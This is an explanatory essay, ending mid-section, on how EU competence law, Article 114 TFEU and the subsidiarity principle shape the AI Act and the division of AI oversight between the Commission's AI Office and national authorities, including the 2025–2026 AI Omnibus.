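# EU competence law, subsidiarity and the division of AI oversight between the Commission and the member states

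## The EU's powers, the AI Act and who supervises what

The European Union (EU) can make laws that bind its 27 member states, but only in fields where those states have given it the power to do so. EU lawyers call such a power a "competence", and EU competence law covers who holds which powers and how far the EU may use its own. In 2024 the EU used one of these powers to adopt the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a single set of rules for AI in all 27 states. Under the Act, national authorities supervise most AI products, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the large models on which many of those products run. National security remains the responsibility of the member states.

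### The institutions and the treaties

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes nearly all EU laws and checks that member states and, in some fields, companies follow them. A proposal normally becomes law only if the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament agree on the same text. The Court of Justice is the final authority on what EU law means, and it can annul a law or decision that goes beyond the EU's powers.

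The AI Act took a little over three years to complete this process. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, a reference database on the EU, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal deal that December, and the two bodies formally approved it in March and May 2024. The first large amendment moved much faster. The Commission proposed this AI Omnibus in November 2025, and the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before some of the duties it postponed would have begun to apply.

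The Omnibus also lets a company fined by the AI Office under the new rules for AI systems go to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or raise the fine. Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the national court may review whether the proposed coercion is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary.

All these institutions draw their powers from two treaties. The Treaty on European Union, signed at Maastricht in 1992, sets out the general principles. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lists the fields in which the EU may act and the procedure for making law in each. The founding states signed it in Rome in 1957 under its original name, the Treaty establishing the European Economic Community.

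Both the AI Act and the Omnibus are regulations. Regulations end with a standard statement that they are "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". Companies in Lisbon and Tallinn must therefore follow the same text, without needing a national law to put it into effect. A directive, the other main type of EU law, sets a goal and leaves each state to write its own law to reach it.

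### Kinds of power, and three questions about using them

The TFEU sorts most EU powers into three kinds, and the European Commission publishes a list of what falls under each. Where a power is exclusive, only the EU may make law, and the states apply it. Exclusive powers include customs, competition rules for the single market and monetary policy for the euro countries. Where a power is shared, both may legislate, but the states may do so only as far as the EU has not. Shared powers include consumer protection, transport, energy, the environment and the single market, which the treaties call the internal market and which is the area where goods, services, people and capital move freely between states. Where a power is supporting, as in industry, culture, tourism and education, the EU may help and coordinate but may not replace national laws with its own.

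Artificial intelligence is on none of these lists, so a law on AI has to be based on a field that is listed. The AI Act rests mostly on the internal market, which lets the EU write binding rules. Under industrial policy alone, the EU could have done little more than support what the states were doing. But the EU shares its internal market power with the states, so it has to justify acting instead of leaving the matter to them, which it would not have to do in an exclusive field.

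Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets out the three principles behind that demand. Under conferral, the EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and all others remain with the member states. Under subsidiarity, it may act outside its exclusive powers only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim and the EU can achieve it better. Under proportionality, it may go no further than its aim requires.

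Subsidiarity and proportionality govern only the use of powers the EU already has, so whether it has a power must be settled first. Because the treaties leave national security to each member state, for example, there is no need to ask whether the EU would handle it better.

### What the AI Act regulates

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, takes its method from EU product-safety law. Most duties begin when a company first makes something available in the EU, which is called placing it on the market. Most fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer. In the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, for example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer.

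The legal definition of an AI system, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers any machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because this definition is broad, the Act sorts systems into four tiers of risk.

The top tier consists of practices that the EU bans outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added by the Omnibus, took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

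High-risk systems remain legal but carry the heaviest duties of any permitted system. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as AI-based medical software, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use on a list attached to the Act, which spans eight areas, including hiring, credit, education, policing and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

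None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for products, because technical standards were late and many states had not set up their authorities in time. Much of the work that the Act assigns to national supervisors is therefore still to come.

Some systems below the high-risk tier have only transparency duties. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and those who publish deepfakes have had to label them. The remaining systems, the great majority, have no new obligations.

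This sorting depends on what a system is for, so it doesn't work for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many different systems. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The model is the trained core, and the system is what somebody builds around it and offers for use. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model that drives it may also be inside other companies' products. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Their providers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

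Providers of the most capable models, called general-purpose models with systemic risk (advanced models for short), have additional duties. They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm (chemical or biological attacks, serious cyberattacks, loss of human control), report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

A model counts as "advanced" in this sense if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because capability is hard to measure, the law also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. This threshold appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and 10^25 is ten million billion billion.

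A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by persuading the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act, and it can change the threshold itself. Some such flexibility is unavoidable because the definition is relative. A model that led the field two years ago may no longer match the leaders, although the amount of computation that went into it never changes. The member states can object to a change in the threshold through the Council, but the Commission makes all of these decisions, and no national authority classifies models.

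### Making rules and enforcing them

In the EU, the power to make common rules is separate from the power to enforce them. Only the EU may legislate on customs, for example, but national administrations inspect the goods. Similarly, the EU wrote the General Data Protection Regulation, but national data protection authorities enforce it and must cooperate in cross-border cases. Lawyers call this indirect enforcement, and it is the usual arrangement in the EU. Enforcement is direct when the Commission or another EU body deals with companies itself, as the Commission does with the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

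The AI Act mixes direct and decentralised enforcement. Marcelin calls it a hybrid model and reports researchers' view that the decentralised part still dominates, which could lead to uneven enforcement. Zenner's *The AI Act* (2024) supports them on the dominance, at least by number of tasks. In the Act's first month, it counted 88 responsibilities for the national level, 55 of them categories of enforcement activity. The direct part is smaller but covers the most powerful technology. *Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models.

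In the treaties, an exclusive competence is a field in which only the EU may make law, whereas in the AI Act and the Omnibus "exclusive" describes which authority may enforce existing rules. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, even though the AI Act is based on the internal market power, which the EU shares with the member states. Article 88 provides that this arrangement does not affect the division of competences between the EU and the states under the treaties.

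The Commission argues for common rules on the grounds that 27 different national responses could fragment the market. Someone can accept this and still want national authorities to enforce the common rules, since those authorities know the local employers, banks and hospitals. Central enforcement needs a further justification, such as scarce expertise or the wide reach of a few models.

### Who supervises what

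Three kinds of authority supervise AI under the Act. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and any legal reference to it is a reference to the Commission. Each state has at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks products already on the market, now including AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, does this for AI systems that EU bodies use. The AI Board, with one representative from each state, advises and coordinates but does not supervise companies.

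The same product can fall under any of these supervisors. If a Spanish firm builds a CV-sorting tool on a model licensed from OpenAI, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. If OpenAI built and sold the same tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both, under a rule that the Omnibus rewrote and made subject to exceptions. Employers who used the tool would still answer to their national authorities. If an EU agency used it to choose staff, the European Data Protection Supervisor would be the supervisor. If an intelligence service commissioned a version solely to vet its own agents, the Act would not apply. Article 2(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so the Act would still cover a tool that also had ordinary customers.

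Whoever supervises an AI system also enforces the bans and transparency duties that apply to it, as the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Enforcement of both began on 2 August 2026. In early December 2026, the division of supervision is as follows.

| Subject | Supervisor | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
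| General-purpose models, including advanced models | The Commission alone, through the AI Office | Duties since August 2025 for new models; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Systems built on the provider's own model, and systems in very large online platforms or search engines | The AI Office; for systems on a provider's own model there are exceptions, such as regulated products and critical infrastructure | Bans and transparency duties in force; high-risk duties still to come |
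| Other high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 (listed uses) and 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Prohibited practices | The AI Office, national authorities or the European Data Protection Supervisor, depending on the system | Eight bans since February 2025, the ninth since 2 December 2026 |
| Systems used by EU bodies | The European Data Protection Supervisor | Bans and transparency duties in force; high-risk duties still to come |
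| Systems used exclusively for national security, defence or the military | Each state, under its own law | Outside the Act |

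## The internal-market legal basis and what it lets the EU regulate

Under the principle of conferral, the EU may use only the powers the member states have given it in the treaties, and only to attain the objectives the treaties set. Each EU law must therefore rest on a treaty article that authorises it, called its legal basis. The Court of Justice can annul a law if that article does not cover what the law does.

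Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, explains that the treaties have no article on AI because their drafters did not foresee the spread of digital technology. The EU has had to rely instead on its internal market power in Article 114 TFEU, which lets the Parliament and the Council bring national laws closer together where this helps the internal market to work. Marusvić calls this a functional power because it is defined by its purpose rather than by a subject area. It can cover tobacco, seal products, guns and chatbots, provided that the law really serves trade between the member states, so its scope depends largely on how strictly the Court reads that condition.

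### The Article 114 test

The leading judgment is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (C-376/98) from October 2000, known as Tobacco Advertising. The EU had banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products. The treaty did not allow it to harmonise national health laws for their own sake, so it had used the internal market power. Germany challenged the ban, and the Court annulled it. The Court held that the treaty gives the EU no general power to regulate the market, because such a power would contradict the principle of conferral. A law based on the internal market power must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for the internal market. Differences between national laws and an abstract risk that they will obstruct trade are not enough to justify one.

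The Court found that the EU could have banned tobacco adverts in newspapers and magazines, because some states already restricted such adverts and a magazine that was lawful in one country might have become impossible to sell in another. It also found that the EU could not ban adverts on ashtrays, parasols and cinema screens, because doing so did nothing to help anyone trade in those things. The directive also failed to guarantee that products complying with it could move freely between states. The EU later passed a narrower ban, covering mainly the press, radio and the internet, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

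The most important part of the judgment for a new technology concerns future obstacles. Marusvić explains that the EU may act against them if the "multifarious development of national laws" makes them likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. In a 2015 case on the EU's ban on seal products (C-398/13 P), the Court added that a law's preamble need only describe the general situation and the law's general aims, without counting or naming the states whose rules cause the obstacles. So the EU needs a plausible account of how national laws are likely to develop, but the Court doesn't require much proof of it.

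The Firearms judgment of December 2019, *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (C-482/17), concerned how far a market law may pursue other aims. After terrorist attacks, the EU had tightened its gun directive and banned some semi-automatic weapons for civilians. The Czech government argued that the true purpose of the changes was to fight crime and terrorism. The Court rejected the challenge. It held that once a law meets the conditions of Article 114, lawmakers may treat public safety as decisive in their choices, and that they may update an existing market law when circumstances change.

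### The Commission's argument in 2021

The Commission cited the Firearms judgment for the test when it proposed the AI Act. It argued that AI was already part of the vast majority of products and services. Some member states were considering their own rules to keep AI safe and compatible with fundamental rights. The Commission argued that those rules would probably differ, which would split the market and leave companies unsure which requirements applied to them. Common rules on developing, selling and using AI would prevent this. The Commission also relied on a 2006 judgment, better known for its ruling on the EU's power to create agencies, in which the Court accepted that differing technical requirements can justify action under the internal market power. The Commission proposed common technical standards for that reason.

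The Commission's evidence that national rules were diverging was thin, since it pointed to national plans and not to laws. The finished Act is hardly firmer. Its third recital (recitals are the numbered explanations that open an EU law) refers to states that "have already explored the adoption of national rules". After Tobacco Advertising and the seal case, that is probably enough. Marusvić infers from the same wording that the EU could not have used the other ground for Article 114, which is to remove distortions of competition caused by differing national rules. The Commission's argument was also about AI systems. Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations on the 2021 proposal, so the market case for that chapter depends even more on divergence that had not happened.

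Limits on live facial recognition by the police in public places do not help trade, and the Commission accepted in 2021 that they were unrelated to the functioning of the internal market. Because they restrict how the police process biometric data, meaning data on people's faces and other bodily features, the Commission based them on Article 16 TFEU, which lets the EU make rules on the protection of personal data. The final Act also uses Article 16 for its limits on police use of AI to predict individuals' crimes and to sort people by their biometric data.

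The choice of treaty article affects where the rules apply. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs from parts of EU police and justice law, so the Act's market rules bind them but some of its police rules do not.

### How the legal basis shaped the Act

Product-safety law was the EU's best-tested use of Article 114. The EU sets one list of requirements, the maker checks the product against it, and the product may then be sold in every member state. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision that set out a common framework for such laws. The market surveillance authorities also come from product-safety law. This approach makes protecting a right a matter of product quality. The Act treats discrimination by a hiring tool much like loose parts on a toy, as a defect for the provider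 to find and fix before sale.

The same logic explains why most duties begin when a provider places something on the market. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before that point, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some duties affect the design stage, since the provider of a high-risk system has to use suitable training data from the start. But a provider that abandons the system before release has not broken the rules on data quality.

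Common rules also displace national ones. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that where an EU law harmonises a field completely, member states must set aside their conflicting rules and accept products that comply with the EU's. They add that Article 114 leaves little room for the alternative, a general EU minimum that each state may build on. In a 2016 tobacco case, *Philip Morris* (C-547/14), the Court indicated that a law would lack a valid basis if it let states add requirements in the areas it had harmonised. This follows from *Tobacco Advertising*, where the missing guarantee of free movement was one reason the Court struck down the ban. However, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also quote Stephen Weatherill, a leading scholar of EU trade law, who calls the rulings on minimum rules "a mess".

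Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried mainly that the draft AI Act covered all AI systems but imposed requirements on only a few. A member state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems sold on its territory, or to make them accessible to disabled people, would have had to use narrow exceptions in Article 114 and get the Commission's approval, although the draft required neither. The draft's effect on national rules about how people use AI, as opposed to how companies sell it, was unclear. They gave the example of France's transparency rules for public-sector algorithms, which the French courts might have had to disapply. Even if the Act did not affect such rules, companies could still challenge them under the treaty's guarantees of free movement.

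Lawmakers addressed part of this in the final text. States may keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and they may restrict remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, more tightly than the Act does. Deployers of high-risk systems must still meet their other duties under national law. But the first recital bars states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it, and the short list of permissions suggests that anything not on it is forbidden. For example, a national safety test that every advanced model had to pass before sale would be hard to defend, because none of the permissions covers it.

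### A model that never leaves the company

The market trigger causes the most difficulty when a company keeps its strongest model to itself, as already happens. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased model that performed noticeably better than its other models on many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

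If such a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the Act presumes it to be an advanced model. Even so, its developer has duties under the Act only if the developer has placed the model on the market.

Under the AI Act, a company that runs a model only for its own staff doesn't seem to have placed it on the market. Placing on the market means making a model available for the first time on the EU market, and making available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The company supplies its model to nobody. The definition of a provider also requires having placed the model on the market, so on this reading the company isn't the provider of its own model.

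The Act also applies to AI systems when they are put into service, which covers supply for a company's own use in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues on this basis that the Act could reach AI systems that developers deploy internally in the EU, since Article 2, on the Act's scope, does not expressly exclude internal use. The argument is good for systems, but it has little effect in this case. An in-house coding assistant is not on the high-risk list, and the Act's duties to test for large-scale harm are in the chapter on models, for which Article 2 mentions only placing on the market.

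Recital 97 complicates this. It treats a company's model as placed on the market if the company builds it into its own system and sells that system or puts it into service. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties, and if nobody's rights are affected. Under the recital, advanced models should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". Models used only for research, development and prototyping before release are also exempt.

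Lawyers can read these passages in at least three ways:

- **Narrow.** In-house use never counts. Recitals have no binding force of their own, and the Court does not let them override the articles that follow. "Always" then means only that advanced models on the market get no exemptions.
- **Intermediate.** In-house use counts if the company needs the model to provide something it sells, or if the use affects people's rights. Otherwise the exemption would serve no purpose, because nobody has to exempt what the law never covered.
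- **Broad.** In-house use of an advanced model always counts, apart from genuine research before release, because "always" cancels the exemption for this class.

The Commission took something close to the intermediate reading in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Its examples of placing a model on the market include using the model in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines show how the AI Office is likely to approach a case, but they do not bind the Court.

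The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act, does not settle the matter. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic and OpenAI have, accept that they should manage large-scale risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the main document they must give the AI Office, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, is due around the time of release, so they may never have to submit one for a model they keep in-house.

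Under the intermediate reading, the result for a model like Model 2 depends on the word "essential". If the model writes code that runs the company's public chatbot, or generates training data for its next commercial model, the AI Office can argue that it is essential to a product. The company can reply that another model would have done the job only slightly less well. It can also say that the work is research, but that reply becomes weaker as daily use increases. Outsiders cannot check any of this, because it concerns how the company organises its own work.

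The intermediate reading also fits Article 114 better than the broad one. A model that never circulates creates no obvious obstacle to trade, so a duty covering every in-house model would need a separate justification. A 2002 judgment on cigarettes (C-491/01) might provide one. The Court accepted that the EU could apply its tar and nicotine limits to cigarettes made in the EU for export, because they might be re-imported and undermine the rules at home. By analogy, the EU could argue that in-house models need rules because they shape the models that companies sell. That argument is plausible for a model that trains or writes code for commercial products, but a model that does neither has little connection to the market.

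### Whether the market power is stretched too far

Critics of the AI Act's legal basis object that the Act uses a power over trade to protect rights and safety. Weatherill calls the general problem "competence creep", the gradual growth of EU action into fields the states never handed over. Marusvić sets out the case against the Act in these terms. In Tobacco Advertising the Court refused to let the EU use its internal-market power where harmonising the market was only incidental to another purpose. Recital 6 of the AI Act puts fundamental rights and the EU's values at the centre of AI regulation. If protecting rights is the core aim, the Act may have the wrong legal basis.

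Marusvić also thinks the internal-market basis may weaken the protection the law provides, because a product safety law turns rights into technical checks and focuses less on systems below the high-risk tier.

The Court has never required a market law to be only about the market. In Tobacco Advertising, it said that health protection could be a decisive factor in a lawmaker's choices, so long as the law meets the conditions of Article 114, and it reasoned the same way about public safety in the Firearms case. Article 114 also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when its proposals concern health, safety, the environment or consumers. Marusvić concludes that the AI Act builds a "common regulated market", in which trade rules and public interests are treated together, but concedes that this may strain the limits of Article 114.

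The reply seems stronger for safety than for rights, because Article 114 lists safety among the aims that market laws should pursue but doesn't list fundamental rights. The duties on advanced models concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they raise less doubt on this point than the rules on hiring or credit. However, the evidence of diverging national laws is weaker for these duties.

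Recent judgments tend to support the reply but do not settle the matter. *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Media Services* (2026), from the Institute of European Media Law (EMR), a German research body, summarises several of them. In June 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on Greek broadcasting rules that exempted internet broadcasters from a duty to respect human dignity. It held that such an exemption would undermine both the single market in audiovisual services and the protection of dignity, two aims that the EU directive on those services pursues together. That directive is based on neighbouring treaty articles about services, but its mixture of aims is similar.

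In November 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, which rests on Article 114. EMR reports that the court allowed the lawmaker broad discretion in preventing systemic risks. But the arguments EMR summarises concern Amazon's fundamental rights, not the choice of treaty article.

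A more direct test is Hungary's action against the European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 regulation that protects editorial independence and media pluralism. Hungary's first argument, as recorded in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024), is that Article 114 is the wrong legal basis. It contends that the law's real aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law, that the law does not identify the obstacles to trade it is meant to remove, and that differences between national rules do not by themselves justify using Article 114. Hungary also argues that the law intrudes on national security. Liberties (2026), a civil-liberties group that filed observations supporting the law, described the case as pending in January 2026, and EMR's selection of rulings up to April includes no judgment in the case.

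A ruling for Hungary would not invalidate the AI Act. The Act regulates things that companies sell across borders, sets technical requirements for them and guarantees free movement to those that comply, which the tobacco advertising ban did not. The ruling would, however, give companies a reason to challenge the Act. The two-month deadline for member states to ask the Court to annul it passed in 2024, but a company that challenges a fine from the AI Office can still argue that the rule behind the fine has no valid basis in the treaties. A developer fined over a model it had never released would have the strongest case.

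## The subsidiarity test and how it was argued in 2021 and 2026

Even if Article 114 covers everything in the AI Act, the EU must still satisfy subsidiarity, because it shares its internal market power with the member states. Subsidiarity had little influence on whether Brussels or the national capitals would supervise AI companies, although it seems the obvious rule for deciding that. In 2021 the Commission used the principle to argue for common rules, and in 2025, when it asked for more supervisory power, it hardly argued subsidiarity. Neither proposal drew nearly enough objections to force a review.

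### Insufficiency and added value

Under the subsidiarity test in Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim and the EU can achieve it better. The first condition covers action by regional and local authorities as well as central government, and the second requires the EU's advantage to come from the scale or effects of the action. The EU might run a better complaints service for chatbot users than some states do, but if the national services work well enough, it should leave the job to them.

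Under the article, the EU may act only "if and in so far as" these conditions hold. On a strict reading, each substantial part of a law must pass this test. The EU could then be entitled to write common rules for AI but still need a separate reason to enforce them itself.

The test has a weakness, though, because it starts from the objectives of the proposed action, and the EU chooses those. A single state could plausibly protect job applicants from biased software on its own territory. But if the aim is for the same rules to apply to that software in all 27 states, no state can achieve it alone, and the EU passes the test almost by definition. Laws based on Article 114 nearly always have an aim of this kind, because they have to improve the internal market. The argument that the EU has the power to act therefore also largely justifies its use of that power.

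### What national parliaments can do

Protocol No 2, an annex to the treaties, sets out the procedure for applying the principle. The Commission must attach to each draft law a detailed statement that lets others judge whether it respects subsidiarity. The statement must use qualitative and, wherever possible, quantitative indicators to support the claim that the EU would do better than the member states. The Commission then sends the draft to every national parliament. Once all the language versions have arrived, each chamber has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion, a formal objection explaining why it believes the draft breaches subsidiarity.

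Each national parliament has two votes, split between its chambers if it has two, which makes 54 votes across the 27 member states. If reasoned opinions account for a third of the votes (18), the Commission must review its draft. EU lawyers call this a yellow card. For drafts on police cooperation and criminal justice, a quarter is enough. After the review, the Commission may keep, amend or withdraw the draft, but must give reasons.

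If the objections reach a majority of the votes on an ordinary draft law, the Commission must justify keeping it, and either 55% of the Council's members or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament can then stop it. This procedure is known as the orange card, and national parliaments have not yet triggered it. They have reached the yellow card threshold three times, over proposals on the right to strike (2012), the European Public Prosecutor's Office (2013) and workers posted abroad (2016). The Commission withdrew the first, without conceding a breach of subsidiarity, and kept the other two.

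Most submissions from national parliaments to Brussels are not reasoned opinions. A chamber can comment on any aspect of a proposal at any time, in what the Commission calls the political dialogue. The European Parliament files a submission that raises no subsidiarity concern as a "contribution". The European Commission's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) shows that parliaments sent the Commission 360 opinions in 2021, the year it proposed the AI Act, and that only 16 were reasoned opinions. There had been nine in 2020 and none in 2019. The European Parliament counted 24 for 2021, probably because one opinion can cover several proposals. No proposal drew more than three reasoned opinions.

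### How lightly the Court reviews subsidiarity

A member state can ask the Court of Justice to annul a law for breaching subsidiarity, and can do so on behalf of its parliament. Companies can raise the same point when a dispute about the law reaches a court. In the three decades after the principle took general effect in 1993, the Court did not annul any law on this ground.

*Vodafone* (C-58/08), decided in June 2010, is the usual example of how the Court of Justice reasons about subsidiarity. The EU had capped both the wholesale prices that mobile operators charged each other for calls made abroad and the retail prices that customers paid. Vodafone and other operators argued in an English court that the retail caps were a matter for the states, and that court referred the question to the Court of Justice. In a few paragraphs, the Court held that wholesale and retail prices depended on each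 other, so lawmakers could legitimately conclude that a common approach to both was necessary and that the EU could best provide it. The Court did not ask for evidence that national regulators would have failed.

*Philip Morris* (C-547/14), a 2016 tobacco case that also bears on how far states may add to harmonised rules, is closer to the AI Act. The law banned cigarettes with flavours such as menthol, both to ease trade and to improve health. The Court accepted that states might protect health better by themselves. But the market would split if some states allowed menthol cigarettes and others banned them, and because the two aims depended on each other, the EU could pursue both. The Court also looked for the EU's reasons in the Commission's proposal and impact assessment, not only in the text of the law. The AI Act combines trade with safety and fundamental rights in much the same way,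 so a subsidiarity challenge to its common rules would almost certainly fail.

A state would also gain nothing by showing that its own AI authority was excellent. When Estonia objected that EU accounting rules for small companies took no account of its situation, the Court replied in 2015 (C-508/13) that subsidiarity does not limit the EU's powers based on the situation of any one member state.

The Court can be stricter about evidence under the related principle of proportionality. In October 2024 it annulled an EU rule that made haulage companies bring their lorries back to base every eight weeks, because Parliament and the Council could not show that they had had enough information to judge its effects. The Court has not yet annulled an EU rule on subsidiarity grounds for lack of evidence.

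### The Commission's case in 2021

The *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the Commission's AI proposal, sets out the argument for EU action in two short passages, one on necessity and one on added value. The argument has four main premises.

The Commission concluded that states could not deal with AI effectively alone, because it often relies on large and varied datasets and companies can embed it in any product or service that circulates freely in the internal market. This argument is convincing for a medical device or a recruitment tool sold in 15 countries. It is much less convincing for software that one city commissions to allocate its own social housing, which never crosses a border but which the Act may still classify as high-risk. The Commission would reply that the supplier may want to sell the same software to a city in another state,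 and under the Court's case law that is probably enough to justify EU action.

The next argument is that the states' planned AI laws would differ, a forecast that also supports the legal basis. States that are drafting AI laws are plainly able to regulate AI, but they can't produce the same law by acting separately, so the insufficiency condition has little to do with whether states are able to act.

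The Commission then argued that different national rules would split the market, slow the uptake of AI and fail to secure safety and fundamental rights across the EU. The trade argument is sound, but the protection argument needs more support than the Commission gave it. Twenty-seven different laws need not protect people less than one common law, and some states might have chosen stricter rules than the EU did. A common law would benefit people in states with weak rules or none, but people in states that would have gone further might lose protection. Under *Philip Morris*, this objection has no legal force because the Court lets the trade aim justify EU action on both, but it remains a fair objection to the policy.

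Finally, the Commission reported that all member states had supported coordinated action at EU level in their responses to its 2020 White Paper on AI. This is weak evidence for either condition. Agreement among governments does not show that national action would be insufficient, and subsidiarity is also meant to protect regional and local authorities, which national governments may be willing to overrule. "Coordinated action" could also mean much less than a regulation that replaces national rules. The unanimity does help explain why so few people contested the point afterwards.

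On added value, the Commission promised economies of scale, a competitive edge for European industry, protection of the EU's technological sovereignty and influence over global rules. These are reasons for wanting EU action, but they have little bearing on whether the member states could have managed without it.

### Common rules do not settle who enforces them

All four premises concern the content of the law, and national authorities could apply common rules on AI as they already apply the General Data Protection Regulation. The European Commission compared five policy options, ranging from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI application, and these differed in what companies would have to do.

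It came closest to an argument about enforcement in its list of objectives, which said that national authorities might lack powers over companies outside their jurisdiction, resources, or a mechanism for joint investigations. It wanted clear rules on dividing supervision between the national and EU levels. These are real problems, and the first two are worse for a small state facing a large American developer. But the natural remedy for the third is to create a mechanism, such as mutual assistance or a joint team. The Commission's 2021 proposal took this approach, leaving the supervision of companies to national authorities and adding a European board to coordinate them.

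The final Act gave the Commission sole charge of general-purpose models, but its formal statement on subsidiarity was not expanded to reflect this. Recital 176 lists the Act's objectives as a better-functioning internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. It then repeats the treaty's wording that the states cannot sufficiently achieve these objectives and the EU can do so better. A single sentence covers the whole regulation, from labels on deepfakes to the Commission's exclusive powers, and it doesn't mention supervision.

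Central supervision of models could still pass the test. A handful of companies supply the same models to all 27 states, which fits the treaty's "scale or effects" criterion, and lawmakers also had practical reasons for centralising supervision. The Court reads a law's preamble in context and would probably accept these reasons. But the case for central enforcement has to rest on them and not on the 2021 argument.

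### Seven contributions and no objection, 2021 to 2023

National parliaments were the obvious bodies to press this point. The European Parliament's register page for the AI Act proposal, *COM(2021)0206*, lists seven submissions, from both Czech chambers, the Portuguese Parliament, the Bundesrat (which represents Germany's state governments), the Polish Senate, the Italian Chamber of Deputies and the French Senate. All seven appear under "Contributions", so none was a reasoned opinion. The Commission's breakdown of the 16 reasoned opinions it received in 2021 also shows none on the AI Act. Nine concerned a package of climate laws, three health, two migration, one minimum wages and one value-added tax.

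Even if all seven had been reasoned opinions, they would have carried only eight of the 18 votes needed for a yellow card. Two of them could not have counted anyway, because the Italian submission reached the European Parliament in April 2022 and the French one in April 2023, one and two years after the Commission made its proposal.

National parliaments may use a contribution to criticise how a proposal organises supervision, but contributions carry no votes. The 2021 text also gave them little reason to complain of centralisation, since it kept supervision of companies at national level. Negotiators settled the Commission's exclusive powers over general-purpose models in the deal of December 2023, eight months after the last of the seven submissions arrived. Protocol No 2 gives national parliaments eight weeks to examine the Commission's draft, and the period does not restart when the Council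 and the European Parliament change the text. The national parliaments therefore never had a formal chance to test the most centralised part of the AI Act against subsidiarity. Their governments could still object in the Council, but a government that helped negotiate a compromise is unlikely to do so.

### Two sentences in the AI Omnibus

The Commission's AI Omnibus proposal of November 2025 gave national parliaments that chance. Among many other changes, it would move oversight of a large number of AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. This time the transfer was in the Commission's own draft, so the eight-week procedure applied to it.

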